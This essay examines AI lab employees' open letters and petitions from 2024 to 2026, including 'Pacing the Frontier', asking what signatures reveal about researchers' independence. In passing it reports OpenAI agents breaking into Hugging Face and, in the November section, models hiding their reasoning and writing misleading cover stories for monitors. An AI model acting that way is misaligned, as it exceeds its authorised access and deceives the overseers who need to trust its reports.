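In June 2024 thirteen people published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two were from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints the letter, in which the signers asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism, to support open criticism, to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

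The signatories were criticizing their current or former employers and evidently thought this was risky. The current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, and nearly everyone who gave a name had already left. Platformer complained that the signatories called OpenAI reckless without giving many details, though people bound by confidentiality agreements could not easily have given more.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI replied to the letter by saying that rigorous debate was crucial and pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its safety committee. OpenAI had already removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers in May, so the letter did not cause that change. California's SB 53 later met one of the letter's requests, for an anonymous internal channel, but legislators may have had other reasons for including it.

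One would expect a profession to make demands like these. They concern the right to state a judgment, and they would be just as useful to a researcher who thought the danger was small. But the thirteen people making them, nearly all from one company, could not claim to speak for researchers at rival labs.

### Military work at Google

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its contract's limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and for weapons that kill without human control. Lee (2026) reported that current and former employees of two competitors, OpenAI and Google, were supporting Anthropic by signing a joint petition, "We Will Not Be Divided", against both uses of their own companies' AI. Employees who only wanted their own company to win would have welcomed Anthropic's trouble, so the petition is good evidence of a standard shared across companies.

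A research scientist at Google DeepMind later published an account of the dispute there. He helped organize a petition asking Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that lacked the two limits. About 250 colleagues signed within a day or two. In March Dean and other researchers from Google and OpenAI signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The brief reportedly made some officials warier of Google, which had given up a military contract after staff protests in 2018. In April more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work.

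Google signed a classified contract that month anyway. It lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google cannot veto lawful government decisions. The researcher had drafted 25 pages of stricter contract terms and oversight rules. He writes that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told him to have policy staff evaluate his proposals, and that no evaluation followed.

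He then resigned. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his account. In it, he could name only one other person who had left over the contract. Sofia Liguori's departure over military work came later. His version of private conversations is hard to check, and he may overestimate what Dean could have achieved by threatening to leave. But the contract shows that the staff campaign failed to win a binding limit.

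He had also asked for help outside Google. At a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit with individual members, its leaders said they planned to poll the members on whether to support Anthropic. By his account, they never held the poll, and the association made no statement. Time was short, and the association may have had reasons he did not find convincing. Still, an established profession has a society that can object when individual members can't risk doing so, and AI researchers had no organization that did this when they needed it.

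A public pledge proved to be a weak substitute for licensing. In 2018 Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind had promised neither to participate in nor to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Dean and Hassabis stayed after Google signed the contract. They could argue that its wording discourages such weapons, and that supplying a general-purpose system is different from helping to build weapons. If they had been licensed engineers, a board could have ruled on that argument, but people who sign a pledge interpret it for themselves.

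### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

The largest joint statement came on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. "Pacing the Frontier" says that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It adds that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing the most advanced AI development.

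The statement does not ask any company to slow down now, which its supporters regard as a strength. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, argues that people could sign it whether or not they thought a slowdown was already necessary, and that many fewer would have signed stronger wording. The same post quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, who welcomed the statement but criticized it for "softpedaling". He thought that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, they would close it at once.

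The signatories' comments show how much disagreement the wording allowed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good without careful planning. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also reports that John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

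Members of a profession can disagree, as doctors do, but a professional standard has to help them decide what to do in a particular case. If a manager tells a researcher to start a training run that she considers reckless, "Pacing the Frontier" contains no instruction to refuse and no agreed rule of her field that she could show the manager.

### Who signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a copy of the signatory list that a GitHub user saved on the first day. It contains 1,134 signatures. The table combines it with Andrew Trask's estimates, quoted by Mowshowitz, of the share of staff who had signed by that evening. Trask took each company's staff count from LinkedIn.

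| Employer | Signatures | Share of all signatures | Estimated share of staff | A senior signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 17% | 1.9% | Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI |
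| Others | 18 | 2% | No estimate | John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines |

The total had reached 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026). The number from OpenAI later grew to 394, the count given in the dismissed researchers' letter.

Anthropic employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI employees. That could be because Anthropic's chief executive had signed, or because the company attracts people who already worry about AI. The figure for Google is harder to interpret, since the list includes people from its cloud business as well as DeepMind.

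The signatories also included non-researchers, among them a recruiter and a public-sector account executive at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta. Any employee of a frontier AI company could sign, so the statement resembles a petition by an industry's workforce more than a resolution by a scientific society. Even so, the leading scientists of several rival companies signed it, as did many well-known safety researchers.

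On the first day, 267 signers, or 24 percent, withheld their names. Fewer would probably have done so if signing had seemed entirely safe, especially at companies whose leaders were on the list. Some may have feared their managers, but others may have wanted to avoid online abuse or trouble with a future employer. There seem to be no reports that anyone lost a job or a promotion for signing.

### How the companies and the government responded

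Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On June 4, almost eight weeks before its employees signed, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. Employees of at least one company were therefore repeating its published position on this issue.

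The outside experts interviewed for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) nevertheless took the statement seriously. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project found the agreement striking because the companies are rivals. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause later but did not want one now.

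The federal government gave the signatories little encouragement. Altman said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, but in September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause", because China would not. President Trump later called demands for a slowdown a "hoax", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). OpenAI signed an accord with Trump in the autumn, but the signatories had requested an international effort.

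State politicians were more sympathetic. The employees had asked the government to coordinate the companies, but in a letter of September 4, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs themselves to coordinate the pace of development. Several signatories had warned that antitrust law could hinder this.

The labs did make some changes that summer. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some model training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August the company slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By September 3 OpenAI had released Astra and begun training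 a more powerful model. OpenAI's stated reasons for slowing down concerned its own models, so it might well have done the same without the petition.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had signed "Pacing the Frontier", announced that he was leaving Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both endorsed it. Coxon had worked at both companies, on how to train models rather than on safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were racing because they trusted themselves more than their competitors.

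*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He gave up his job a few weeks before Anthropic was expected to sell shares to the public, but nobody seems to have reported how much equity he lost, if any. Without that figure, and without knowing whether he had another job to go to, it is hard to say how much he sacrificed by speaking out.

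Two of Coxon's senior colleagues supported him publicly and stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was right that people there believed AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance above 10 percent within a decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept companies building AI.

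Writing this about an employer that was about to go public took some courage. But Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon more clearly about the danger than about the company's conduct. Hubinger added that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", which is nearly the opposite of calling it irresponsible. Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, so he was not suggesting that management was unaware of the danger.

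Company leaders said similar things that month. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that two days before Coxon's announcement, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. After Hubinger's post, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. The colleagues' support may have encouraged him to write it, but Anthropic had held a similar view since June. Senator Bernie Sanders, who already wanted stricter rules, said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

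### The concerns reported in November

By November some employees had begun to doubt that their leaders would act on what they said. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Researchers described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

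Researchers and employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. Their anonymous criticism is sharper than anything in "Pacing the Frontier". The same concerns evidently existed at two competing companies. But some of the sources were outsiders, and an article based on unnamed sources can't show how common each opinion was.

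OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Its point about internal models is a fair objection to one proposal under discussion, that companies stop releasing their best models and use them only internally. Outside researchers would then have even less chance to check them. Neither company said that the employees' complaints had prompted its precautions.

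### How much an approved statement reveals

A signature reveals less about a researcher's independence when her employer approves of the statement. Suppose half of a lab's researchers are independent and the other half sign only what seems safe. If management opposes a statement, perhaps 60 percent of the independent researchers sign it and 10 percent of the others. The chance that a given signatory is independent is then

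60 ÷ (60 + 10) ≈ 86 percent

If management endorses the statement and half of the cautious researchers sign as well, the chance falls to

60 ÷ (60 + 50) ≈ 55 percent

That is hardly better than the 50 percent one would have guessed without seeing the signature. The numbers are invented, but they show why 250 signatures on a petition against a Google contract may be better evidence of independence than many more on a statement that Altman's company helped write.

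Executives' agreement does not make the signatories insincere, since researchers may have persuaded the executives in the first place. According to Curi, employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Shortly before the California decision, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had criticized OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in Massachusetts and other states. On auditing, then, employees seem to have wanted something that at least part of the company had opposed. But OpenAI attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology, and other sources say that executives were adapting to political pressure and trying to get the most favorable rules they could.

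Staff and executives may also sincerely agree and still change very little. Axios compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would rather all slow down than all race, but gains by racing whatever the others do. An executive can therefore honestly call for restraint and keep building. More signatures from people who already agree do not remove the incentive to race.

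A profession could in principle remove this competitive pressure, because its members work for all the competitors. If enough researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta refused the same kind of training run until it passed an agreed test, no lab that complied would fall behind the others. The researchers would need to agree on the test, trust one another to keep refusing, and be hard to replace with newcomers or AI. None of the statements since 2024 committed its signatories to anything like this. Coxon and the researcher who left DeepMind each withdrew their own labor, and both companies could carry on without them.

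The petition's signatories may still face a better test of their independence. Anthropic is now a public company, OpenAI is preparing to become one, and the president opposes a slowdown. If either company stopped supporting pacing, researchers could ask its employees to sign the same text again, under their own names, to learn how many had been expressing their own views.
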